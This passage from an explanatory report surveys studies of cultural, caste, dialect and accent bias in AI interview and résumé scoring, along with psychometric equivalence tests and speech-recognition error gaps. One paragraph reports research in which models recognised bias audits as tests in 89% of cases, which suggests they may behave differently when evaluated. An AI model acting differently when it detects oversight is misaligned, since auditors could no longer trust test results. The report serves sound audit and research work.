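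Roy and colleagues found the same contrast within a single set of models. When they asked the four models to invent names for people in various occupations, only 8% to 11% of the surnames belonged to Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, constitutionally protected groups that make up about 29% of India's population. But when they put such surnames on résumés and asked the models to score them out of 100, the surnames had no significant overall effect. A model can evidently associate a caste with fewer occupations without scoring a résumé lower, at least when it has a clear job description.

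Although there was no average effect, some scores changed with the applicant's surname. For a software job where the résumé lacked two requirements, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. For a legal job, Nemotron gave "Sneha Yadav" 78 and "Sneha Jha" 55. The study classed Nadar and Yadav as protected-group surnames. Roy and colleagues picked out these cases afterwards, so they are probably extreme. One difference favoured the protected group and the other did not, so they look more like erratic scoring than caste bias. Even so, an applicant could lose 23 points because of a surname.

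At least one test of scoring has found a difference by caste. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 working paper by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. Surnames are an imprecise signal of caste, and a model may not recognise what they imply. Rao and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their own null result. An assessor can check whether a model recognises the signal by asking it separately what it infers from each name.

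Stating a person's caste removes that uncertainty. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) wrote 39,150 requests for advice on pay and prices in India's technology sector. Each mentioned one of 87 identities, covering caste, religion, region, gender, disability and urban or rural location. Requests that differed only in the identity mentioned produced figures that differed by 20.2% on average across nine models.

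That number measures how far apart the answers are, not a 20% penalty against one group. For each pair of requests, Nair and colleagues divided the difference between the two answers by their average, ignoring which was higher. Salaries of 10 and 12 lakh rupees (a lakh is 100,000) give a gap of 18%, whichever group gets more. A model that changed its answer at random whenever the wording changed would therefore score badly.

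The researchers used Kendall's W to check whether the same groups kept faring worse. It is 0 when the rankings of groups are unrelated from one request to the next and 1 when they are always the same. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, at 0.34. DeepSeek V3.2 and the Indian model Sarvam 105B had the largest gaps but the least consistent rankings. The models therefore ranked groups with some consistency, but much of the 20.2% seems to be instability. The models were also advising the people described, not selecting them for a job.

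### Changing the wording instead of the name

If the models in Rao and colleagues' study were responding to style, changing an answer's style but not its content should change its score. Researchers have tried this in several experiments.

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) prepared two answers to each of 100 interview questions for software jobs: a direct one, and one that made the same points with hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven models, most of them small, gave the direct answers an average of 3.28 out of 5 and the hedged ones 2.61. The researchers state in the abstract that hedged answers were rated 25.6% lower, but 2.61 is about 20% below 3.28. The larger figure seems to come from dividing by the lower score.

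Kharchenko and colleagues treat this as evidence of gender bias because women hedge more. The corpus study they cite found 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words among female interviewees and 20.3 among male ones. This difference is far smaller than the one between Kharchenko and colleagues' two sets of answers, so the penalty for a typical woman would probably be slight. Rao and colleagues also found no significant link between hedging and scores in their real interviews. It is also debatable whether a hedged answer has the same content as an unhedged one, since an interviewer could reasonably want to know how sure a candidate is.

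Dialect is more clearly connected to social groups. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared model ratings of text in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own consistent grammar, and Standard American English. All 19 models rated the AAVE text lower for hireability, and the difference was significant in 14. The gaps for professional tone and for sounding educated were more than twice as large, and they were significant in every model. The study found that discrimination became near-universal when dialect, rather than a name, signalled race. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grows when models compare the dialects directly.

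The best evidence on second-language speakers comes from Japan. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) paired emails by learners of Japanese, such as requests for a recommendation letter, with versions rewritten by native speakers. Six language models and 1,536 Japanese people rated the writers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written the emails.

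| Rating of the writer | How much lower learners scored: Japanese raters | How much lower learners scored: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency (fluent, clear, precise) | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Status (intelligent, competent, educated) | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate) | 0.49 | Lower than for human raters |

A lower fluency score for a learner's email is not necessarily unfair, because the email may really be less fluent. The status scores are more troubling because raters judged the writers less intelligent and competent even though the emails made the same requests. All six models did this, including the Japanese-specialised PLaMo Prime 2.1. The models also scored learners differently depending on their first language, such as Chinese or French, which the human raters did not do to a significant extent.

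Orita and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have changed the emails' level of formality, and they studied emails rather than job interviews. But they compared two versions of the same message, which the comparison of Indian and UK transcripts did not do. The models were given no names, so the study also shows that removing names would not protect second-language writers. Because the models and people agreed, an employer that checked its tool only against its own recruiters' ratings could mistake a shared bias for accuracy.

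Together, these experiments make it plausible that style accounts for some of the Indian transcripts' lower scores, but they can't show how much. To find out, researchers could rewrite the Indian answers in the style of the UK ones and vice versa, have people from both countries check that the content hadn't changed, and then score the original and rewritten answers.

### Changing the language of the prompt

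An employer that recruits in several countries may also write its instructions to the model in several languages. Guey and colleagues built BiasLab, an open-source tool, to test whether a model's preferences depend on the language. It presents a statement such as "Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers", then its mirror image, and asks how far the model agrees with each. Strong agreement counts as +2 and strong disagreement as −2. If *a* is the average agreement with the first statement and *b* with the second, then

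preference = (a − b) / 2

A model that agrees with everything scores zero, because *a* and *b* are equal. The mirrored statements therefore reveal a fault that a single question would miss. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, agreed that a five-day week benefits organisations more than a four-day week, and also agreed with the reverse.

Guey and colleagues tested ten models on six workplace topics in 12 languages, collecting 43,200 responses. They report that every model favoured female managers, but their figures suggest a weaker result. Nearly all the models disagreed with both the statement that men are more effective and the statement that women are, but disagreed more strongly with the one about men. GPT-5.2, for example, had a preference score of −0.51 and scored −2.00 on the statement about men (*a*), so by the paper's formula its score on the statement about women (*b*) must be −0.98.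 Guey and colleagues describe this as partial endorsement of the claim about women, apparently because they read a figure whose sign they had already reversed.

For each topic, the preferences had the same direction in all 12 prompt languages, but their strength differed by up to 0.84 between languages on a scale from −2 to +2. Nair and colleagues, however, compared English with Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common online in India, and found that the average gap between identities rose from 27% to 39% for DeepSeek V3.2 and fell from 14% to 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. An assessor therefore can't assume that a test in English covers other languages.

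BiasLab also has limited relevance to the London and Bangalore interviews. None of its six topics concerns nationality, religion, caste or first language, and agreeing with a statement about managers is a different task from scoring a manager's answers. A model might firmly reject the claim that British applicants are better than Indian ones and still give lower scores to answers in Indian English.

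### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is related to the cue. The table lists the tests that changed one thing and kept everything else in the material the same.

| Study | Models | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Indian names on interviews | No effect of caste or region; no robust effect of gender |
| Gao and colleagues | 14, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.4-mini | Black and White names | GPT-3.5 favoured White names; later models showed no gap or the reverse |
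| Vohra and Ravikiran | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and three others | Names from four US racial groups | No significant effect |
| Roy and colleagues | MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra, GPT-OSS-120B | Caste surnames; first names from five groups | No overall caste effect; other group differences in Nemotron only |
| Nair and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sarvam 105B | A stated identity | Large changes in pay advice, partly consistent in direction |
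| Kharchenko and colleagues | Seven, including Llama 70B and Phi-4 | Hedging | Hedged answers scored about 20% lower |
| Orita and colleagues | Six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Learners' or native speakers' wording | Learners scored lower in every model |

Names had small or inconsistent effects in the more recent models, while wording had larger effects, mostly in one direction. One likely reason is that companies have trained models not to discriminate by race or sex, and a name is an obvious signal of both. A model can't ignore wording, because wording is part of what it has to judge.

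Models may also recognise that they are being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one application under names from different racial groups, then asked in a separate session what the request had been for. In 89% of cases, the answer described it, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias. The models also ranked all four applicants equal every time, but they did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect the otherwise identical content. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness.

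Whether a model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer also affects how much bias a test can detect. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from each résumé to check whether the models' assessments would change. Nemotron's score out of 100 fell for all 14 jobs, but its yes-or-no recommendations became less favourable for only two. A yes-or-no test that barely detects three missing qualifications is unlikely to detect the effect of a name unless it includes a very large number of applications, as Gao and colleagues' test did.

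When a model compares applicants, the order in which they are listed can affect the result as much as their identity. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as any demographic effect they measured, although the difference was within the margin of error. Roy and colleagues found the opposite tendency. All four models they tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first. An assessor therefore has to run each comparison in every order to avoid mistaking an effect of position for an effect of culture.

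### What an assessor can do with a counterfactual test

A counterfactual test doesn't need real applicants, so an employer can run one before using a tool. It also doesn't need large numbers of people from each cultural group, a requirement that seriously limits auditors when they compare selection rates. The same test can cover regional writing styles, second-language errors and local qualifications, if someone can produce a convincing pair of documents for each.

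*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* points out that researchers need dozens of these matched résumés for each type of job and must repeat the exercise whenever a developer retrains the model. Repeating it is necessary because the results can change. The OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured White names in 2023, favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no gap in 2026. An employer relying on the 2023 result today would be looking for a bias that was no longer present in 2026.

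Assessors who report a passed test should also state what disparities it could have detected. A simple way to find out is to plant a known disparity, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. If an assessor secretly lowers one group's scores by a quarter of a point and the analysis doesn't detect it, then a finding of "no significant difference" is little evidence against gaps of that size.

Some cultural differences can't be tested with counterfactual edits to an applicant's answer. An assessor can change the name on an answer, correct its grammar or remove "I think" without changing the applicant's claims. But suppose an applicant in Bangalore credits her team for a successful project, where an applicant in London would have described his own part in it. Rewriting her answer so that she claims the credit would change what she said she did, so the assessor needs other evidence of how well she would do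 the job.

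## Testing whether a score means the same thing in different cultures

Psychologists who give the same test in several countries have long had to look for evidence of measurement equivalence, which means that equally able people from different countries can expect the same score.

Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment*, give the example of a geography test that asks for the capital of Poland. The question is fine if researchers only want to know how many pupils in each country know that fact. If they use it to measure general knowledge of geography, it favours central European pupils over Australian ones. Bias is therefore a property of a particular comparison rather than of the test. A test may be biased when researchers compare Germans with Japanese people but not when they compare Germans with Danes. Likewise, a vendor that has compared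 its interview tool's scores only for British and Indian applicants still doesn't know whether the scores mean the same thing for Nigerian applicants.

### Three kinds of test bias

Construct bias occurs when the quality that a test is supposed to measure isn't the same in each culture. Van de Vijver and Tanzer give the example of filial piety, or being a good son or daughter. A Chinese questionnaire would ask about readiness to support one's parents financially in old age, which is marginal to the Western idea. Self-promotion in interviews, one of the qualities that Rao and colleagues asked language models to score, raises the same problem. Where modesty is the norm, an applicant with a low score may have many achievements but think it rude to list them.

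Method bias comes from how people take the test. In one experiment that van de Vijver and Tanzer describe, British children copied patterns better than Zambian children with pencil and paper, but the Zambian children did better with iron wire, which many Zambian boys used for making models. A recorded interview similarly favours applicants who are used to talking to a webcam. Method bias also comes from applicants' limited command of the interview language, and from differences between the groups in age, education or motivation. It usually affects every question, so it shifts a group's average score.

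Item bias affects a single question. For example, applicants from cultures where open disagreement is normal will probably answer "Tell me about a time you disagreed with your manager" more frankly. If the software draws questions at random from a pool, an applicant's score depends partly on which questions they get.

An employer can drop a biased question, or offer a practice session to applicants who have never recorded themselves. Construct bias is harder to fix. Van de Vijver and Tanzer suggest comparing only the behaviours that both cultures count as part of the quality being measured, and acknowledging that the measure is incomplete for one of them.

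### How equally able people can get different scores

Psychologists often describe a test score with a simple equation:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The loading is how many points one extra unit of ability adds to the score. The intercept is the part of the score that doesn't depend on ability, and the error is random variation that averages to zero.

Suppose the interview tool has a loading of 0.5 in both London and Bangalore, and the employer sets a pass mark of 2.8. The table shows the expected scores of three applicants.

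| Applicant | Intercept | Ability | Expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Pass |
| Bangalore, equally able, lower intercept | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.6 | Fail |
| Bangalore, less able, same intercept | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | Fail |

The first two applicants are equally able, but only one passes. The third is less able than the Londoner, and the tool scored both by the same standard. The employer sees only a gap of 0.4 points and can't tell which of the two Bangalore applicants it has rejected. The 0.44-point gap that Rao and colleagues found between UK and Indian transcripts is ambiguous in the same way.

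Psychologists have argued over this ambiguity for decades. Van de Vijver and Tanzer cite a dispute about intelligence tests. Arthur Jensen held that differences between cultural groups on suitable tests reflect real differences in ability, while Jane Mercer replied that the groups were not equally familiar with such tests. They disagreed about the intercept, that is, whether equally able people from different groups would get the same score on average.

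### Three levels of equivalence

How far an employer can compare scores depends on which parts of the equation are the same in both groups.

With configural equivalence, the same questions reflect the same ability in each group, though perhaps more strongly in some groups than in others. With metric equivalence, these strengths, called loadings, are equal too, so an extra unit of ability adds the same number of points everywhere. Van de Vijver and Tanzer compare this to the Kelvin and Celsius temperature scales. A rise of ten degrees is the same on both, but their zero points are 273 degrees apart, so a reading of 20 is a different temperature on each. An employer whose tool had only metric equivalence could rank the Bangalore applicants against each other but could not apply London's pass mark to them.

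With scalar equivalence, the intercepts are also equal, so scores can be compared directly. Any employer that uses one pass mark for both cities assumes scalar equivalence, whether or not anyone has tested it.

Unequal loadings can do harm even when the two groups have the same average score. Suppose the tool has an intercept of 1.0 and a loading of 0.5 in London, but an intercept of 1.6 and a loading of 0.3 in Bangalore. Applicants with an ability of 3 score 2.5 in either city. Applicants with an ability of 5 score 3.5 in London and 3.1 in Bangalore. If the average ability is 3 in both cities, the average scores match, but an employer that takes only people who score above 3.3 will reject excellent applicants from Bangalore while accepting equally able ones from London.

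A stricter definition, which William Meredith proposed in 1993, also covers the random error. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives it as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here *X* is the score, *ξ* is the ability, *g* is the group and *F* is the whole distribution of scores. People with the same ability should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Suppose applicants with an ability of 4 have an expected score of 3.0 in both London and Bangalore, but the standard deviation is 0.2 in London and 0.4 in Bangalore because of poor transcription. With a pass mark of 2.8, about 16% of these applicants would fail in London and 31% in Bangalore, although their average scores are identical.

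Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers estimate it from each person's scores on several questions. They fit the equation to all the questions at once, then refit it with the loadings forced to be equal across groups and check whether it fits the data much worse. Then they do the same with the intercepts. A tool that reports only a single hireability score doesn't provide enough data for these tests.

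Even with several scores, the method can find a question that is out of line with the others, but not a penalty that falls evenly on all of them. Suppose each applicant answers five questions, each with a loading of 0.5, and the tool takes 0.4 points off every answer from Bangalore. The scores are then the same as if the Bangalore applicants' ability were 0.8 lower. A language model that gives lower scores to a way of speaking will probably do so in every answer, so this is the kind of penalty an assessor of interview tools most needs to find.

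### Differential item functioning

A question shows differential item functioning when people from different groups who are equally able overall have different expected scores on it. The most popular check, according to van de Vijver and Tanzer, is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure. To use it on an interview, an assessor would mark each answer as good or not good and count each applicant's good answers. The assessor would compare London applicants who have three good answers with Bangalore applicants who also have three, and do the same for every other total. If 60% of the London applicants and 40% of the Bangalore applicants with the same total did well on the question about disagreeing with a manager, and the gap was similar at other totals, that question would be suspect.

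The assessor needs the score for each question as well as the total, and enough people with each total to compare. The procedure doesn't require data on job performance. But it also misses bias that affects every question, because the total comes from the same tool. If every answer from Bangalore loses points, the assessor will match strong applicants there with weaker ones in London, and each question will look fair.

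Translation can cause this kind of bias on a large scale. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested language models to compare the difficulty of questions in English and in other languages. In a set of mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average was 31.8%, and in Swahili it was 69%. For the affected questions, the chance of a correct answer typically changed by about 38 percentage points. These figures can't be applied to human applicants, since a model may have learned less from Swahili text, but they are a good reason not to assume that a translated question is as difficult as the original.

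### Checking scores against later performance

To find a penalty that affects every answer, an assessor needs information from outside the tool. The usual source is a criterion such as later job performance. A score has predictive bias if people with the same score go on to perform differently depending on their group. The standard test is a regression:

performance = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group) + error

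Here *group* is 0 for London and 1 for Bangalore. If *c* and *d* are both zero, a score predicts the same performance in both cities. If *d* is zero and *c* is positive, Bangalore employees do better than Londoners with the same score, so the tool underrates them. If *d* isn't zero, the score predicts performance better in one city than in the other.

This test can separate the two explanations in the earlier example. Suppose that performance equals ability, ignoring random error. A Londoner with a score of 2.6 has an ability of 3.2. If the tool has a lower intercept in Bangalore, an applicant there with the same score has an ability of 4.0, so *c* is 0.8. If the intercepts are equal, *c* is zero.

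US law bans adjusting employment test scores by race or national origin, so an American employer that finds a positive *c* would have to change the tool instead of adding points. But when a gap in scores reflects a real difference in average performance, adjusting the algorithm to shrink the gap creates predictive bias in the other direction.

Checking that scores correlate with performance equally well in each group isn't enough. In the lower-intercept example, the correlation could be the same in London and Bangalore even though the tool underrates everyone in Bangalore. Vendors' validation studies mostly report correlations. For example, *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff et al., 2024) tested a HireVue system in five organisational samples and found a correlation of 0.24 between scores and job performance, which means the scores accounted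 for about 6% of the variation in performance.

*Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews nearly 20 studies of this kind and gives a typical correlation of about 0.20, similar to that of mental ability tests. Campion concludes that there is enough evidence to support using machine learning in hiring, and that machine learning doesn't widen gaps between racial groups or between men and women. These findings are useful, because employers should compare an interview tool with the recruiters it would replace, not with a perfect test. But a model trained to reproduce recruiters' ratings will consistently reproduce any bias in those ratings, so Campion's claim that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias" can't be right.

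Few employers publish the regression test. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, a study on Amazon's research site, reports one. It compared machine scores of applicants' spoken answers with supervisors' ratings and found correlations between 0.08 and 0.21. It found no predictive bias, but with correlations that low, the scores are weak predictors of later performance in any group.

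### Professional guidelines

Two professional bodies have published voluntary guidance based on these methods. The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contain 18 guidelines, ranging from checks before a test is adapted to documentation for the adapted version. Van de Vijver was on the committee that prepared them. The guidelines recommend that developers provide statistical evidence that the construct, the method and the items are equivalent in every population that will take the test, and recommend against comparing scores between populations without it.

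The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the main US body for psychologists who work on hiring, published recommendations on AI-based assessments in 2023. SIOP says that scores from these assessments should be fair and unbiased, relate to the job, predict performance and be consistent, and that developers should document their decisions well enough for someone else to audit them. The recommendations extend SIOP's general principles for selection tests, which Campion treats as one of the field's two foundational authorities.

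The International Test Commission wrote its guidelines mainly for tests with fixed questions and a fixed scoring key. In an AI interview, a model scores the answers, and its scoring can also differ between cultures. Even if an employer translates its questions perfectly, the model could score the answers differently in each language. An assessor who follows the guidelines therefore has to apply them separately to the questions and the scoring model.

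### Equivalence tests on AI scores

Researchers who build systems to judge people from video were slow to adopt these methods. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2021) notes that most research in the field ignored psychometrics entirely. More recent studies have begun to use it.

*Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, by Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), is the closest study to the London and Bangalore case. They used two sets of recorded mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants, transcribed each interview by hand and with four speech-recognition methods, and trained scoring models on the different transcripts. The commercial transcription services were less accurate for some groups in nearly all the comparisons, which included people who spoke English as a second language. But this did not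 lead to meaningful bias in the interview scores. The scores matched the original ratings about equally well in each group, and the gaps between groups were about as large as in those ratings.

This is reassuring about one possible cause of the Bangalore applicants' low scores, but not about the others. Hickman and colleagues tested only whether the models added bias to the ratings they were trained on. If the people who rated the interviews had marked down second-language speakers, a model that copied their ratings perfectly would still have passed. The researchers also trained models specifically to score these interviews, whereas the employer in the example asks a general-purpose language model for a rating.

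Language examinations offer larger samples. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 on 480 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The model scored another 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. Trained human raters had already placed every essay in a low, medium or high band, so Gayed could compare the model's scores for essays that people had judged similar in quality.

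Within each band of human ratings (low, medium or high), the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish than to those whose first language was Japanese, Korean or Chinese. On a scale of 0 to 5, the gap was 0.21 points for low essays, 0.33 for medium ones and 0.30 for high ones. Among essays that people had rated low, the model put about half of the European writers' essays in a higher band, compared with about a third of the East Asian writers'.

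Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may respond to features of a writer's first language that are unrelated to quality, or the bands may be too wide. The medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and the European writers' essays may have been nearer the top of it. The published figures fit the second explanation well.

| First language | Essays that human raters placed in the high band | Model's score relative to others in the same band (standard deviations) |
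|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 |

The languages fall in almost the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Wide bands could produce this pattern even if the model were perfectly fair. German writers do better overall, so their medium essays are more often close to the high band, and a fair model would score them above other medium essays. But a model that exaggerated differences the human raters also saw would produce the same pattern, so the figures don't rule out bias. The raters' exact scores would help distinguish these explanations, but the public data contain only the bands.

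Any assessor who matches people on a rough measure of ability can run into this problem. It also affects the "India" label, because Hindi speakers scored above the average for their band and Telugu speakers scored below it. An employer that calculated one figure for India would miss this difference.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reported a more favourable result for a French language certificate. It used three measures of fairness, including the conditional score difference, which shows whether a candidate's group still helps to predict the gap between machine and human scores once the human score is known. It found no bias by gender, task or the language that candidates normally use. Small effects appeared only among essays on which the human raters agreed poorly, where the human score is the least reliable guide to the right score. For these essays, candidates'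 usual language accounted for 11% of the variation on the conditional measure in one model.

An assessor can also look for unequal treatment before anyone has been hired. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes a regression that predicts a model's score for a candidate from the candidate's group, their skills and other characteristics, and the interaction of each characteristic with the group. The group coefficient corresponds to a difference in intercepts. The interaction coefficients correspond to differences in loadings and show, for example, whether a missing skill lowers women's scores more than men's. This works well for profiles with listed skills, but for an interview, someone would first have to record what each answer contained.

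These results may no longer hold when the scoring model changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 language models repeatedly score the same essays, some of them from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which uses a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient and the most severe models were 219 points apart. Switching between versions of the same model shifted the scores by up to 133 points. In proportion, that would be about half a point on a scale of 1 to 5, more than the gap in the London and Bangalore example. If the vendor updated its model between the London and Bangalore interviews, the update alone could create such a gap. The employer should score all the applicants with the same version and repeat its equivalence tests when the version changes.

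### Biased criteria and small samples

The criterion used in a predictive-bias test may itself be biased. If London managers give their Bangalore staff ratings that are 0.8 too low, the 0.8 advantage in the earlier regression disappears, and a biased tool looks fair. Such bias is plausible, since in the study by Orita and colleagues, Japanese people judged learners of Japanese to be less intelligent and competent than native speakers who made the same requests.

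An assessor can reduce the problem by using several criteria with different weaknesses. Supervisors' ratings can reflect prejudice, output counts ignore much of what a good employee does, and staff turnover depends partly on the local job market. If the tool underrates Bangalore employees by all three criteria, the finding is hard to dismiss. If the criteria give different results, the assessor should report that rather than choose the most convenient one. Raters in both countries can also score a sample of answers without being told which country each came from, although the transcripts may reveal it.

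Sample size is the harder problem. If the employer hires 30 people in each city, the regression has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in performance between cities, among employees with the same score, only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is very large. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, the employer would need about 390 people in each city. Differences in slope are even harder to detect. Older studies of US admissions and employment tests mostly reported no slope differences, but later simulations showed that the usual regression tends to miss them.

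The employer also has no performance data for the people it rejected, who are the people a biased tool harms most. It could avoid this by collecting scores for a trial period without using them, then checking how the people it hired performed. This takes time, and many employers would not hire enough people in the period to learn much.

Vendors are in a better position because they can combine data from many clients, as long as the jobs are similar and the model version is the same. Mock interviews are another option, since nobody has to be hired. Hickman and colleagues had over 1,000 participants in one of their samples. A small employer can at least ask its vendor for such a study and report its own result as a range, such as "between −0.6 and +0.8", so that readers can see how uncertain it is.

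### When communication style is part of the job

An employer might still argue that its tool should reward a direct, confident style because the job requires one. This is true of some jobs. A support agent in Bangalore who talks British customers through a fault has to be clear to them, and a score that ignored this would be worse. But the argument is weaker for a database engineer in the same office, who may never need to describe her achievements to a stranger.

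The employer should therefore name the task that requires the style before it sees how the groups score. It should also say how much of the style the task requires. Many communication requirements are minimums. Once customers can easily follow the agent, sounding more like a Londoner adds nothing. But a language model rating communication from 1 to 5 may keep giving higher scores well beyond that minimum.

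Next, the employer can test applicants on a sample of the work. Campion points out that machine learning makes it practical to score open-ended answers in these job simulations. How well an applicant explains a fault to a simulated customer is much better evidence of that skill than a story about a past success. The simulation still needs an equivalence test, because two people who explain the fault equally well should get the same score wherever they live.

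The employer can also check whether people who have the style perform better within each city. Customer outcomes or error rates would be better measures of performance than managers' ratings. If managers give higher ratings to staff who promote themselves, self-promotion will predict the ratings even if it does nothing for the work.

The employer can sometimes get the information it wants without requiring applicants to promote themselves. The Bangalore applicant who credited her team with a successful project may have led the project. The employer could ask every applicant a follow-up question about their own role, which she could answer without boasting.

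## Errors with accents, dialects and translation

A follow-up question helps the Bangalore applicant only if the software transcribes her reply correctly. The scoring model receives only the transcript, so if a word is wrong, it scores her on something she didn't say.

### From a wrong word to a rejection

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate. Engineers compare the software's transcript with one that a person has checked. They count the words that the software replaced (substitutions, *S*), left out (deletions, *D*) and added (insertions, *I*), and divide by the number of words in the checked transcript, *N*:

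word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

Suppose the applicant says "We migrated the database in March and lost no customer records", and the software writes "We migrated the data base in March and lost customer records". It replaced "database" with "data", added "base" and left out "no", which makes three errors in 11 words, a rate of 27%. The first two are harmless, but the third makes the applicant seem to have lost customer records. If the software had made only that error, the rate would have been 9%, about as good as human transcription.

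Now suppose the tool scores five answers and averages them. It would have given this answer a 4 but gives the garbled version a 2, so her average falls by 0.4. If she would otherwise have averaged 3.0, she now has 2.6 and misses the pass mark of 2.8. The recruiter sees the 2.6 and has no reason to replay the recording. The error changes the decision only for people who would otherwise have scored just above the pass mark. Someone whose average fell from 3.6 to 3.2 would still pass, and someone heading for 2.5 would have failed anyway.

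Word error rate also gives every word equal weight. According to *Beyond WER* (2026), few studies report how often software correctly transcribes names and similar words, although these carry the most information in what language learners say. Rao and colleagues replaced identifying names before scoring, so their comparison could not capture errors in them. Other errors may help an applicant, since a transcript that omits fillers such as "um" is less accurate but probably reads better. *Beyond WER* cites findings that Whisper correctly transcribes only 56% of disfluent words, and that second-language learners use fillers more than twice as often as native speakers.

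### Recent measurements

In the best-known early comparison, from 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers (as summarised in *TRIDENT*, 2025). Developers have since trained much larger models on much more speech, so one might expect the gap to have closed.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested that expectation by running 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including versions of OpenAI's Whisper and Google's Chirp 3, on eight sets of English recordings. In each set they compared a standard accent, usually Mainstream US English, with the accent with the most errors on average. Averaged over the systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English against standard southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers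 of English reading from *The Little Prince*. These figures are for the worst-served accent in each set, so they overstate the gap for a typical second-language speaker.

The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Metzger and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of improvement, but this is slightly too strong. With 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so their test could have missed a moderate decline. Even so, in one of the two sets that improved, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had an error rate 10 points higher for those speakers than for Americans. In the other, the gap widened again with the most recent releases, and Meta's Omnilingual, released in November 2025, was back at the average gap of 9.2 points.

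An employer should probably worry more about what happens when a vendor changes its software. Metzger and colleagues averaged the increase in errors across every pair of systems in which the later one did worse than the earlier one.

| Recordings | Minority accent | Average increase when a later system did worse (points) | Same figure for the standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, scripted | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
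| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR-83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 1 | Nkore (Uganda) | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 2 | Nkore (Uganda) | 14.1 | 2.7 |

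The difference is statistically significant in every set except the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR-83. Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. Developers reported 61 evaluations for these systems and considered the variety of accents in only 12. They would notice before release if a new model got worse at American English, but might miss the same decline in Ugandan English.

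Some of these comparisons don't reflect changes an employer would make. The largest jump, 65 points for Nkore speakers, was between a version of Whisper and a Meta model built to cover more than a thousand languages, and anyone would be unlikely to make that switch for an English interview. The risk from ordinary updates is presumably smaller, but a vendor can measure it only by testing its system on the accents of its actual applicants.

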